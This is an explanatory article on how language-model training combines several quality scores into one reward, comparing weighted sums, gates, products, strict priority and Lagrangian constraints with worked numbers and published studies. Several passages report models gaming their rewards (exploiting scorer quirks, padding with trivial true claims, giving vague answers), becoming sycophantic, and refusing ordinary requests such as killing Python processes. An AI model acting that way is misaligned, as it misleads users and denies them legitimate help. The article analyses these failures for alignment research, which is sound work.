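# Combining several quality objectives into one reward, and the limits of user approval as a target

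## How an answer's qualities become one training signal

A composite reward is a single number, computed from several ratings of one answer, that developers use to train a language model. The ratings cover qualities people want in an answer, such as support in the evidence or ease of reading, and training makes the model more likely to give answers with higher totals. These qualities often conflict, so the reward's designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The designer also has to decide whether and how to use the user's opinion of the answer, which is easy to collect but may be unreliable when the correct answer is unwelcome.

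### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After this stage it can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a strong model at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with fragments of unrelated web text. Developers first address this by training the model to imitate good answers to questions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the developers supply only a judgement of how good each one is.

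OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the training loop. OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It repeats this over many prompts. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, went through this loop with 31,000 prompts.

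During training, a model is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, which researchers call the policy. Training shifts probability between answers according to each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the alternatives. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt from the model, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 would give the same advantages, because only the relative spacing of rewards within the group matters.

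Left to itself, this procedure finds the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer happens to overrate long answers, or answers with a certain opening phrase, the policy drifts towards them. Developers therefore usually charge the model for moving away from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

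Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the current policy and π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The training software estimates it by averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers written by the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and large when the current policy favours text that was very unlikely under π₀. This is useful because over-trained models tend to produce such text. Lambert lists repetition, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes a value of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) to the average. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a large β keeps the model close to π₀,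 while a small one lets it move further away to increase its reward.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), which Lambert reproduces, shows why the penalty matters. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a separate scoring model on each half, and then trained a language model against the first scorer only. Both scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which further gains on the first scorer stopped carrying over to the second. Since both scorers were trained on the same kind of data, those extra gains must have come largely from quirks of the first.

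Some teams have omitted the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names those behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo among them, and Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted towards problems with checkable answers. A program that compares a sum with the known result is harder to exploit than a learned judge of clarity. The original reason for the penalty therefore still applies to rewards built from learned judgements.

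### Why the update takes one number

For each sampled answer, the training software can compute the direction in which to move the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to make that answer more probable. The update multiplies the direction by the advantage and sums over the answers:

change in parameters ∝ Σ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The update for an answer multiplies the direction ∇ log π(y | x) by a single number, the advantage A(y). A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If an answer has five scores, three might call for an increase and two for a decrease, but the formula needs them combined into one number. Computing a separate update for each score and adding the results doesn't avoid this. Each update is proportional to its advantage, so the total is the same as if the five advantages had been added first. The sum still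 sets how much each quality counts relative to the others, possibly without anyone noticing.

The single number also doesn't show which parts of the answer earned it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the scorer usually gives it once, at the end of the answer. Some methods train an additional model to estimate how well the answer is going at each token, so they can credit some passages more than others. GRPO doesn't use that model and normally gives every token in the answer the same advantage. If an answer with five sound paragraphs and one invented statistic scores better overall than the other answers it is compared with, training makes the invented statistic more likely along with everything else. Training can separate the two only over many answers, some with the invented statistic and some without.

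OpenAI says that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape a model's final behaviour. The possible signals it lists include whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Each signal needs a scorer, and the scorers differ considerably in how they work and how trustworthy they are.

### What the scores measure and what the scorers miss

Grounding is how far the evidence available to the model supports an answer's claims. It is similar to truth, but a model may recall a correct date that appears in none of its documents, which makes the claim true but ungrounded. It may also faithfully repeat a document's error, so a grounded claim can be false. The usual way to score grounding is to break the answer into individual claims, compare each with the evidence, and calculate the share that the evidence supports.

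Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*. They trained SearchLLM, which answers search queries on the Chinese platform RedNote, with a reward that includes several grounding checks. These checks cover the opening sentence, the individual claims, how the answer compares with outside knowledge, and whether the model declines to answer when the search finds nothing useful. Simple rules handle format and length, and a large language model judges the rest.

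Such checking is difficult. Wu and colleagues first tried a generative reward model, a language model trained to reason in writing before it gives a score, on a test set labelled by experts. Its verdicts on whether claims were supported agreed with the experts 52.9% of the time. A judge using automatically written criteria reached 66.8%, and the team's own judge, after long calibration against human experts, reached 91.9%. These are the developers' own figures on their own platform's data, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an uncalibrated grounding score may be mostly noise.

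Even an accurate check on an answer's claims can miss problems. In January 2026, a RedNote user asked where to hear a new song for free, and the earlier version of the system recommended its radio premiere in August 2025. The answer cited retrieved documents for the date, which was correct but had already passed. Such a check is also unlikely to flag an answer that leaves out the one fact that matters.

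Safety is how far an answer avoids causing or assisting harm. The typical scorer is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe, and its estimated probability of "safe" can serve as the score. Lambert mentions two, WildGuard and Llama Guard, which chat services can also use to filter prompts and responses. The method's weakness is that a refusal nearly always passes. He recalls that in 2023 the model Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, on the grounds that it should not recommend harming processes. He adds that such cases are also partly due to the instructions a company gives a deployed model. A classifier can also pass a harmful answer, such as a polite recommendation to take out a ruinous loan, because the answer does not resemble the recognisably dangerous content in its training examples.

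Clarity is how easily the reader can find and follow the main point. No rule measures this well, so developers commonly use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade the answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and half are looser principles about organisation, precision and tone. He also reproduces a template for science questions that calls for seven to twenty criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria carry 1 to 5 points, and common pitfalls carry −1 or −2.

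A rubric shows both the judge's standards and what they leave out. Only one of the ten museum criteria includes accuracy, alongside coherence and good organisation. None requires the judge to verify that the artefacts exist, so a fluent list of five imaginary objects could score very well.

Judges assess some qualities much better than others. In Wu and colleagues' system, the criterion closest to clarity is whether an answer puts its core point early. When shown pairs of answers, the rubric judge that scored 66.8% on claims ranked them on this criterion as the experts did about 95% of the time. Comparing two answers is easier than labelling one, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a reward can measure presentation reliably and evidence poorly, and that training will follow the more reliable signal. One judge's scores for different qualities may also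 be correlated, which complicates weighting them.

Wu and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by having two groups of annotators grade the same material. One group saw only the query and the answer, as a user would. The other also saw the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited, which helps annotators catch plausible falsehoods but tempts them to defer to the judge. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups. This process is expensive and has to continue, because each new version of the judge must pass the old tests before the team uses it.

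Actionability is how far an answer tells the user what to do next. The scorer in this case is often a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer. Most reward models learn from comparisons. Raters see two answers and pick one, and the reward model learns to assign scores r such that

P( first preferred to second ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero. Alternatively, raters can mark each answer on a fixed scale, and the reward model can learn to reproduce the marks.

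Either way, the reward model learns to overlook the errors its raters could not spot. One of RedNote's users asked about tumour-like bumps on the leaves of a succulent. The older system advised isolating the plant and then spraying it two or three times with an antibiotic. The disease was fungal, so the antibiotic would have done nothing. Raters who did not know that would have found the reply practical, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score such replies highly.

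Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising the user beyond what the facts or merits support. Agreement alone does not qualify, since users are often right. Sycophancy also includes more than flattery. OpenAI found that its faulty update also made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Unlike on the other four dimensions, a high sycophancy score is bad, so the designer subtracts it from the composite reward. Detecting sycophancy reliably is a separate problem.

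### One reward model with four outputs

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small version of the whole arrangement in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. The team, at HydroX AI, collected 7,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, with responses that people had rated for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained RoBERTa, a compact language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to predict all four ratings at once from a prompt and response. On examples held back from training, its predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the human ratings. After that, they left this reward model unchanged.

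Li and colleagues added the four predictions with equal weights to get the reward. (They call the result an average in one place and a sum in another, but this makes no difference because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor.) They trained three sizes of the open Qwen-2.5 model, sampling four answers to each prompt. They did not penalize drift, reporting that β = 0 worked, and relied on checking the outputs for signs of trouble. The scores of the middle model, with seven billion parameters, changed as follows.

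| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Actionability | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Safety | 0.62 | 0.82 |

All four grades rose, and safety rose most. But the grades came from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so they mainly show that training raised the reward. A blind comparison gives some independent support. Three annotators looked at 100 prompts and preferred the trained model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%, with no preference in the rest. But every prompt in the study came from a collection meant to elicit unsafe output. A polite refusal is often the best answer to such prompts, so these results would hardly reveal whether the trained model had become too ready to refuse ordinary requests.

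With their smallest model, the team also tried training a reward model to predict the combined score directly instead of its four parts. Safety reached 0.72, compared with 0.70 with four outputs, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the model refused slightly more often than necessary. Li and colleagues conclude that separate scores keep one objective from dominating the others. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Both versions estimate the same total, so in principle they should reward the same answers, and differences of a few hundredths on one small model could come from ordinary errors in either reward model. The surer benefit of separate scores is that a designer can see which one changed and adjust its weight.

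More importantly, none of the four scores measures truthfulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that including such a score would be straightforward given the data. But adding another output to their reward model would not be enough, because the model receives only the prompt and the response. It has no evidence to check a claim against unless the user has pasted some into the prompt. Li and colleagues also warn that raters who regard any refusal as polite and safe would teach the model to refuse too often.

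### Three answers to a café owner

These conflicts can all arise in one request. Suppose a café owner wants to open a second shop and asks a language model to confirm that it will pay for itself within a year. The owner's attached figures show an opening cost of 90,000 euros and an expected profit of 3,000 euros a month, so the shop would take thirty months to pay for itself.

The model produces three answers. Answer A says that the shop will not pay for itself in a year on these figures, shows the division, and suggests how much the rent or the opening costs would have to fall. Answer B praises the plan as sound, confirms the one-year estimate, and gives a schedule for signing the lease and hiring a manager. Answer C says that new shops carry risks and opportunities, that results depend on many factors, and that an accountant may be able to help.

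| | Grounding | Safety | Clarity | Actionability | Sycophancy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct, unwelcome) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| Answer B (agreeable) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Answer C (evasive) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The café and the scores are invented. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better in the first four columns but worse in the fifth. The last column is the approval signal, the owner's immediate reaction to the answer, like the one a thumbs-up button records.

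Scorers that all work correctly can produce this table. Answer B is clear, with its verdict in the first line, and it tells the owner what to do on Monday morning. It loses only a little on safety, because safety classifiers don't check for encouragement to sign a lease. Its defect shows up in only two columns, and a scorer has to read the attached figures to fill in either one correctly. Answer C gets full marks for safety and a respectable 0.7 for grounding because it claims almost nothing.

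Training on each column alone would produce a different model. Training on clarity would make answer B more likely, because it scores 0.2 above the average of the three answers, while training on grounding would make it less likely, because it scores 0.33 below the average. Answer C would become more likely with training on safety and less likely with training on actionability. Answer A scores highest on grounding and absence of sycophancy, but lowest on approval.

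## Ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to turn several quality scores into one reward is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Li and colleagues used the simplest weighted sum, giving each of their four scores a weight of one. *SURF* (2026), a paper on choosing such weights, lists the weighted sum among the methods widely used in practice to reduce several objectives to one.

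Suppose a designer who cares most about evidence gives grounding a weight of 0.35, safety 0.25, and clarity and actionability 0.20 each. Leaving sycophancy aside, the correct but unwelcome answer A to the café owner earns

0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.80

The agreeable answer B earns 0.64 and the evasive answer C earns 0.635. A different designer might give grounding and safety weights of 0.1 each, and clarity and actionability 0.4 each. B would then beat A by 0.82 to 0.70, although the scores on each objective haven't changed.

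The ratio of two weights determines how much of one score makes up for a loss in the other. With the grounding-heavy weights, a 0.1 drop in grounding lowers the reward by 0.035, which a 0.175 gain in clarity offsets. With the clarity-heavy weights, a 0.025 gain in clarity is enough. The ratio is the same all along the scale, so a fall in grounding from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by the same amount as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The sum also sets no minimum for any score. Even with the grounding-heavy weights, an answer with no support but perfect scores on the other three measures would get a reward of 0.65, higher than both B and C.

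Summing the scores has the advantage that any improvement on any score raises the reward, so training nearly always has a signal to learn from. The alternatives give up some of that signal to guard against improving one score at the expense of a worse loss on another.

### What linear weights cannot select

An answer is on the Pareto front if no other available answer is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. All three café answers are on it, though C only narrowly, since it beats A on safety by 1.0 to 0.9 and loses to A on every other score. For C to earn the highest weighted sum, safety would need more than two-thirds of the total weight. Choosing weights therefore amounts to choosing a point on the front, although some points can't be selected by any weights.

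Suppose three answers are scored only on grounding and clarity. One is accurate but unreadable (1, 0), one is clear but made up (0, 1), and one is middling on both (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on grounding and 1 − w on clarity, they earn w, 1 − w and 0.45. Since either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, no weighting selects the middling answer. Taking the lower of each answer's two scores does select it, because the answers then earn 0, 0 and 0.45. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which proposes a way of training models for different mixes of objectives, criticizes linear weights for this limitation. Where the Pareto front (the set of best available trade-offs) bends inwards, only its endpoints can earn the highest weighted sum. Linear weights can also give very different answers the same reward, as equal weights do for the unreadable and made-up answers here.

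Defenders of the weighted sum can fairly reply that a policy can mix answers. If it gives the unreadable answer half the time and the invented answer the other half, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middling answer on both objectives. Mixing fills in any inward bend in the frontier of achievable scores in the same way, so if averages are what matters, linear weights miss nothing of value.

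But each user gets a single answer, either unreadable or invented, and not the average. The reply works for qualities that can reasonably balance out over many conversations, perhaps brevity or formality, but it fails for grounding, because one reader's accurate figures don't help another reader who was given false ones. Equal weights also don't guarantee an even mix, because every mixture of the two extreme answers earns 0.5, even if it consists entirely of one of them. It is less clear how often fronts of this shape occur with language models; *ParetoHqD* claims only that they may arise.

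### Minimums, products and transforms

The table applies several rules to the café answers. The gate in the last row withholds the whole reward when grounding is below 0.5.

| Rule | A (correct) | B (agreeable) | C (evasive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, grounding-heavy | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.635 |
| Weighted sum, clarity-heavy | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
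| Clarity-heavy sum with a gate | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 |

Under the minimum rule, R = min(s₁, …, sₙ), a reward of 0.6 guarantees that every score is at least 0.6. However, only the lowest score affects the reward. If answer A's clarity rose from 0.7 to 1.0, its reward would stay at 0.6 until its actionability improved as well. One harsh scorer can also determine the reward by itself. If one scorer's marks run from 0.2 to 0.5 and the others' from 0.6 to 1, only that scorer's marks affect training. The Tchebycheff method, one of the alternatives listed in *SURF*, adds weights, and a small weight can compensate for a harsh scorer. In its simplest form, the reward is −max wᵢ(1 − sᵢ), the negative of the largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score.

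*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum more narrowly. The medical model, from the Chinese company Baichuan, learns partly by interviewing simulated patients, and a checker looks for faults in each exchange. Each type of fault has a factor, around 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing, which multiplies the reward for that exchange. When an exchange has several faults, only the smallest factor applies, so small faults do not add to the penalty for a large one. In the paper's comparison, a penalty for repetition spread over the whole conversation reduced repetition, but logical coherence dropped sharply. Penalising the specific exchange at fault preserved coherence. This result is evidence about where to apply a penalty more than about using the minimum.

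A product, R = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, is less severe. Every score continues to matter, but a low one drags down the whole. Answer A earns exactly twice as much as B. Taking logarithms shows why:

log R = Σ wᵢ log sᵢ

The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms (with all weights equal to one in the plain version), so the exchange rate between scores depends on their levels. A fall in grounding from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers this sum more than three times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. This is a problem near zero, where a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 may be only scorer noise but lowers the sum as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A product also needs scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons do not supply, and two negative scores would multiply into a positive reward. Using a product does not correct a bad choice of weights either, since B still beats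 A by 0.79 to 0.69 if the clarity-heavy weights serve as the wᵢ.

For scores from reward models, a designer can apply a transform before adding. One choice is

u = log σ(r − r₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the answer's score and r₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the comparison formula for reward models, σ(r − r₀) is the predicted chance that raters would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the total is high only when the answer is likely to beat the reference on every quality. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a logical AND. If one answer scores 5 above the reference on one quality and 2 below it on another, and a second answer scores 1 above it on both, the plain sum ranks the first answer higher, by 3 to 2.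 The sum of the logarithms ranks the second higher, by −0.63 to −2.13.

The transform also flattens very high scores, so the policy gains less by exploiting a reward model's mistakes there. In the paper's tests with two rewards, the transformed sum beat the plain sum both when the model wrote many answers and kept the best, and after light reinforcement learning. The paper attributes most of this gain to the AND effect, because those models had moved too little from their starting point to exploit the reward models much. An easy reference leaves little reason to improve, since an answer already 3 points above it gains less than 0.05 by going 3 points further. With a very hard reference, every answer falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the transform does almost nothing.

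### Gates

A gate withholds reward unless a chosen score reaches a threshold t. In its hard form,

R = U if s ≥ t, and R = 0 otherwise,

where U is the reward from the remaining scores. No amount of clarity can then pay for grounding below the threshold. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, mention a close relative, a method called GDPO that can activate some reward terms only once prerequisite scores pass a minimum.

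Hard gates can cause three problems in training. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompts it handles worst. Above the threshold, the gate doesn't reward further improvement. It can also temporarily encourage evasion. Under the grounding-heavy sum, the evasive answer C falls below the average of the three answers and has an advantage of −0.74. A gate at 0.5 sets B's reward to zero, which lowers the average and raises C's advantage to +0.45. Training then makes C more likely until answers like B become rare.

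SearchLLM, the RedNote search system, has a softer gate. Wu and colleagues divide its criteria into a bottom-line layer (factual grounding, basic quality and format) and a behavioural layer (usefulness of the evidence, richness, conciseness and so on). They object to simply adding everything up because of what they call a seesaw effect, in which the model raises the easy scores, such as those based on length, at the expense of factual consistency. Their reward is

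R = B × U
B = exp[ (1/m) Σ log( (sᵢ + δ) / (1 + δ) ) ]

U is a weighted average of the behavioural scores, with weights that experts set, and the sᵢ are the m bottom-line scores. With δ = 0, B would be the geometric mean of the sᵢ, the m-th root of their product. The logarithm would then be undefined at a score of zero, and B would be very sensitive to small changes in scores just above zero. Setting δ to 0.01 keeps the logarithm finite and limits B's sensitivity.

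Failing one bottom-line criterion lowers the reward less when the gate includes more of them, because the m-th root weakens the effect of each failure. Complete failure would leave about 1% of the reward if there were only one criterion, but 46% if there were six and the answer passed the other five. Wu and colleagues tested their judges on six such criteria for grounding and basic quality alone. An answer with one serious fabrication can therefore keep a good part of its reward, though it should still score lower than a comparable answer without one.

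They trained the same model twice, once with the gated reward and once with a weighted sum of the same scores. The table also gives the starting model's scores.

| Score | Starting model | Weighted sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
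| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better than the weighted sum on most scores. It reduced the remaining shortfall in grounding by about two-fifths, but the largest gain was in use of evidence, which belongs to the behavioural layer. Wu and colleagues say that the weighted sum traded bottom-line performance for behavioural gains, and they report that their training curves show this instability. By the end of training, though, the weighted sum had improved all three bottom-line scores over the starting model.

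These figures come from the reward system itself. Wu and colleagues also report a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, in which experts preferred the gated model to representative baselines. In a live test with 10% of traffic for each version, the new model raised the share of answers that users spent time reading by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81% compared with the production model. The production model had no reinforcement learning of this kind, so the live test supports the system as a whole but cannot isolate the gate's effect.

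Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, put a sum inside two gates. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models a tool for looking up safety rules, 107 of them in 21 categories, and trained the models to decide when to consult it. Their prompts were either harmful or merely sensitive, meaning innocent requests that look suspicious. One test question asks how to beat one's wife at checkers, and a model trained by a rival method refused to answer it. The reward is

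R = P_h P_f (R_s + R_c − P_r)

The safety reward R_s is 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt, 0.5 for a safe response to a sensitive prompt, and 0 for an unsafe response. R_c applies only to sensitive prompts and gives 1.0 for helping instead of refusing. P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty tool call. If the model invents rules and presents them as if it had looked them up, P_h is zero and cancels the whole reward. Untrained models sometimes did this. P_f penalises badly formatted tool calls and responses with missing parts.

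The gates enforce honest and well-formed use of the tool, but safety is a term in the sum, so a higher score on another objective can make up for a lower safety score. On a sensitive prompt, refusing scores 0.5, helping safely scores 1.5, and helping in a way that the classifier considers unsafe scores 1.0, twice as much as refusing. This order may be intended, since the prompts are innocent.

After imitation training, the smallest model, with four billion parameters, responded safely to 96.0% of harmful prompts and refused 16.3% of innocent ones. Ordinary GRPO with this reward then raised the rate of safe responses to 99.1% and lowered the rate of refusals to innocent prompts to 4.4%. These results are probably inflated, because the same classifier, Qwen3-Guard, was used for both main reward terms and for the evaluation.

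Even a small penalty can have a larger effect than intended. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues wanted the model to consult the rules less often, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever it did so on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 training steps, it had stopped consulting them on such prompts altogether. Refusals of innocent requests rose from 4.4% to 5.5%, and average accuracy on general reasoning tests fell from 76.5% to 74.5%. A likely reason is that most of the sampled answers already earned full marks on everything else, so the penalty was the only difference between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which made this small difference count as much as a large one.

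### A penalty that grows with competence

SearchLLM's gate rewards usefulness only if an answer is sound. Dou and colleagues reverse this order in Baichuan-M3's reward for factual accuracy, penalizing the model for falsehoods only after it has become useful.

Their starting point was a static penalty:

R = R_task − α × (false claims / all claims)

R_task runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets a medical rubric. Dou and colleagues identify two ways a model can exploit the penalty for false statements. It can add true but pointless statements, which lowers the share of false ones without correcting any errors. It can also give a short, vague answer that contains little to refute. In medicine, this over-caution can leave out information the patient needed.

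Against dilution, they merge claims that say the same thing and give more weight to claims central to the answer. R_fact is then minus the weighted share of claims that a search of medical sources refutes or fails to confirm. Against over-caution, they make the size of the penalty depend on the task reward:

R = R_task + λ(R_task) × R_fact
λ(R_task) = σ( 10 × (R_task − 0.85) / 0.20 )

The multiplier λ on the error penalty is below 0.01 at a task reward of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. The penalty is therefore tiny while a model is still learning to give adequate answers, so it doesn't push the model to avoid errors by writing less. Once the answers are good, the penalty applies nearly in full.

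To test this, Dou and colleagues trained three versions from the same intermediate model. Without any penalty, the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 0.08. The static penalty reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score, as the over-caution argument predicts. With the new reward, the hallucination rate fell to about 0.035 and the score stayed near 0.665. However, the new reward changed both how claims are counted and the size of the penalty, so this comparison does not show how much the growing penalty contributed. In the finished model, training for factual accuracy cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and unconfirmed ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while HealthBench slipped from 66.2 to 65.1 out of 100, a good tradeoff by most standards.

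The formula can also give a worse answer a higher reward. If the café answers' task reward is the average of clarity and actionability, and their share of unsupported claims is one minus grounding, A receives 0.65, C receives 0.35 and B receives 0.25. B scores lowest because its task reward of 0.9 exposes it to nearly the full penalty. If B were less clear or actionable, with a task reward of 0.74, it would avoid the penalty, receive 0.74 and beat A. This problem disappears when fewer than 8% of claims are unsupported. Baichuan-M3's final rate is about 4.5%, so the problem may rarely matter there, but a designer who used the formula for a less accurate model would need to check for it.

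### Strict priority

A strict priority order, also called lexicographic, protects a score at every level, whereas a gate protects it only up to a threshold. The order selects the answers with the highest s₁, then among those the ones with the highest s₂, and so on. *SPA* (2025), which trains models to put harmlessness before helpfulness, states that the model never compromises the higher-priority goal to improve the lower one.

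Finely graded scores almost never tie, so under a strict order the winner almost always depends on the first quality alone. If safety comes first, the evasive answer C beats A by 1.0 to 0.9. If grounding comes first, A wins. A designer can treat scores within 0.1 of the best as equal. With safety first, A and C then tie, B drops out, and A wins on grounding. But choosing the width of that band is another judgement about how much safety to give up for other qualities, which the strict order was meant to avoid.

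For scores rounded to two decimals, a weighted sum with a weight above 100 on the first score and 1 on the second reproduces the strict order exactly. In training, however, the second score would have almost no effect except when answers tie exactly on the first. *SPA* notes that filtering step by step is resource-intensive, and infeasible for fine-tuning language models. It instead approximates the order by training on pairs of better and worse answers built to respect the priority.

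### Constraints and the multiplier

With a fixed penalty for harm, R = r − λc, where c is the harm or other cost, the designer sets a price but no limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, points out that behaviour with a high reward can remain favoured even when it exceeds the acceptable cost. Constrained optimisation starts from the limit:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

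The usual solution still trains on r − λc, but the software adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(ĉ − d) )

Here ĉ is the average cost measured in recent answers and η is a step size. If 15% of answers are harmful, the limit is 10%, and η is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.025. When harm falls below the limit, the multiplier falls and training can focus on r again. The designer sets a limit on the rate of harmful answers, which is easier to discuss with a lawyer or doctor than an exchange rate between objectives, and the procedure searches for the weight that achieves it.

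Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then maximises helpfulness with a limit on average cost and the usual penalty for drift. Girgis and colleagues also credit Moskovitz and colleagues with applying constraints to composite rewards. That method sets a threshold for each component and adjusts the components' weights during training to keep the policy from overoptimising any of them.

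*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Safe RLHF objective without retraining. The model writes several answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest r − λc. The paper describes λ as a shadow price, the economist's term for how much of the objective is lost when a limit is tightened slightly. In theory, expected cost can only fall or stay level as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the right value. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, it was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

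This clear result depends on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, its ratings hardly changed as λ went from zero to well above 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. That is plausible, but the improvement may also appear mainly when the scorers resemble those that picked the answers. Safe RLHF itself, which does retrain the model, achieved the best balance under both kinds of judge.

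A constraint on averages has the same weakness as the mixing argument for linear weights. Suppose the café designer keeps the clarity-heavy weights but requires average grounding of at least 0.8. The best policy gives the correct answer A five times in six and the agreeable answer B once in six, for an average grounding of exactly 0.8. The multiplier settles at 0.2, which raises grounding's total weight from 0.1 to 0.3, and A and B then both score 0.88. One café owner in six still gets the wrong answer, even though the policy satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. They list successors to Safe RLHF, including HC-RLHF, which seeks a guarantee with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

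Even the average is hard to control in practice. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful assistance and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. One problem was that the scorer ranked answers well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. Since the procedure compares the scorer's average with the limit, meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of minus 6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests, and this growing penalty on refusals made the limit on harm harder to meet.

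The other problem was that GRPO cancelled the effect of the multiplier, λ, on harmful prompts. For these prompts, Han's penalised reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the scored probability of harm. A larger λ multiplies every difference between answers by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. The multiplier climbed above 3 with no useful effect, and harm on held-out prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no limits. Standardising each score separately before applying the multiplier, as Girgis and colleagues recommend, reduced harm to 7.6%. Also correcting the scorer's averages against labelled examples reduced it to 4.8%, but refusals on 100 held-out harmless queries rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

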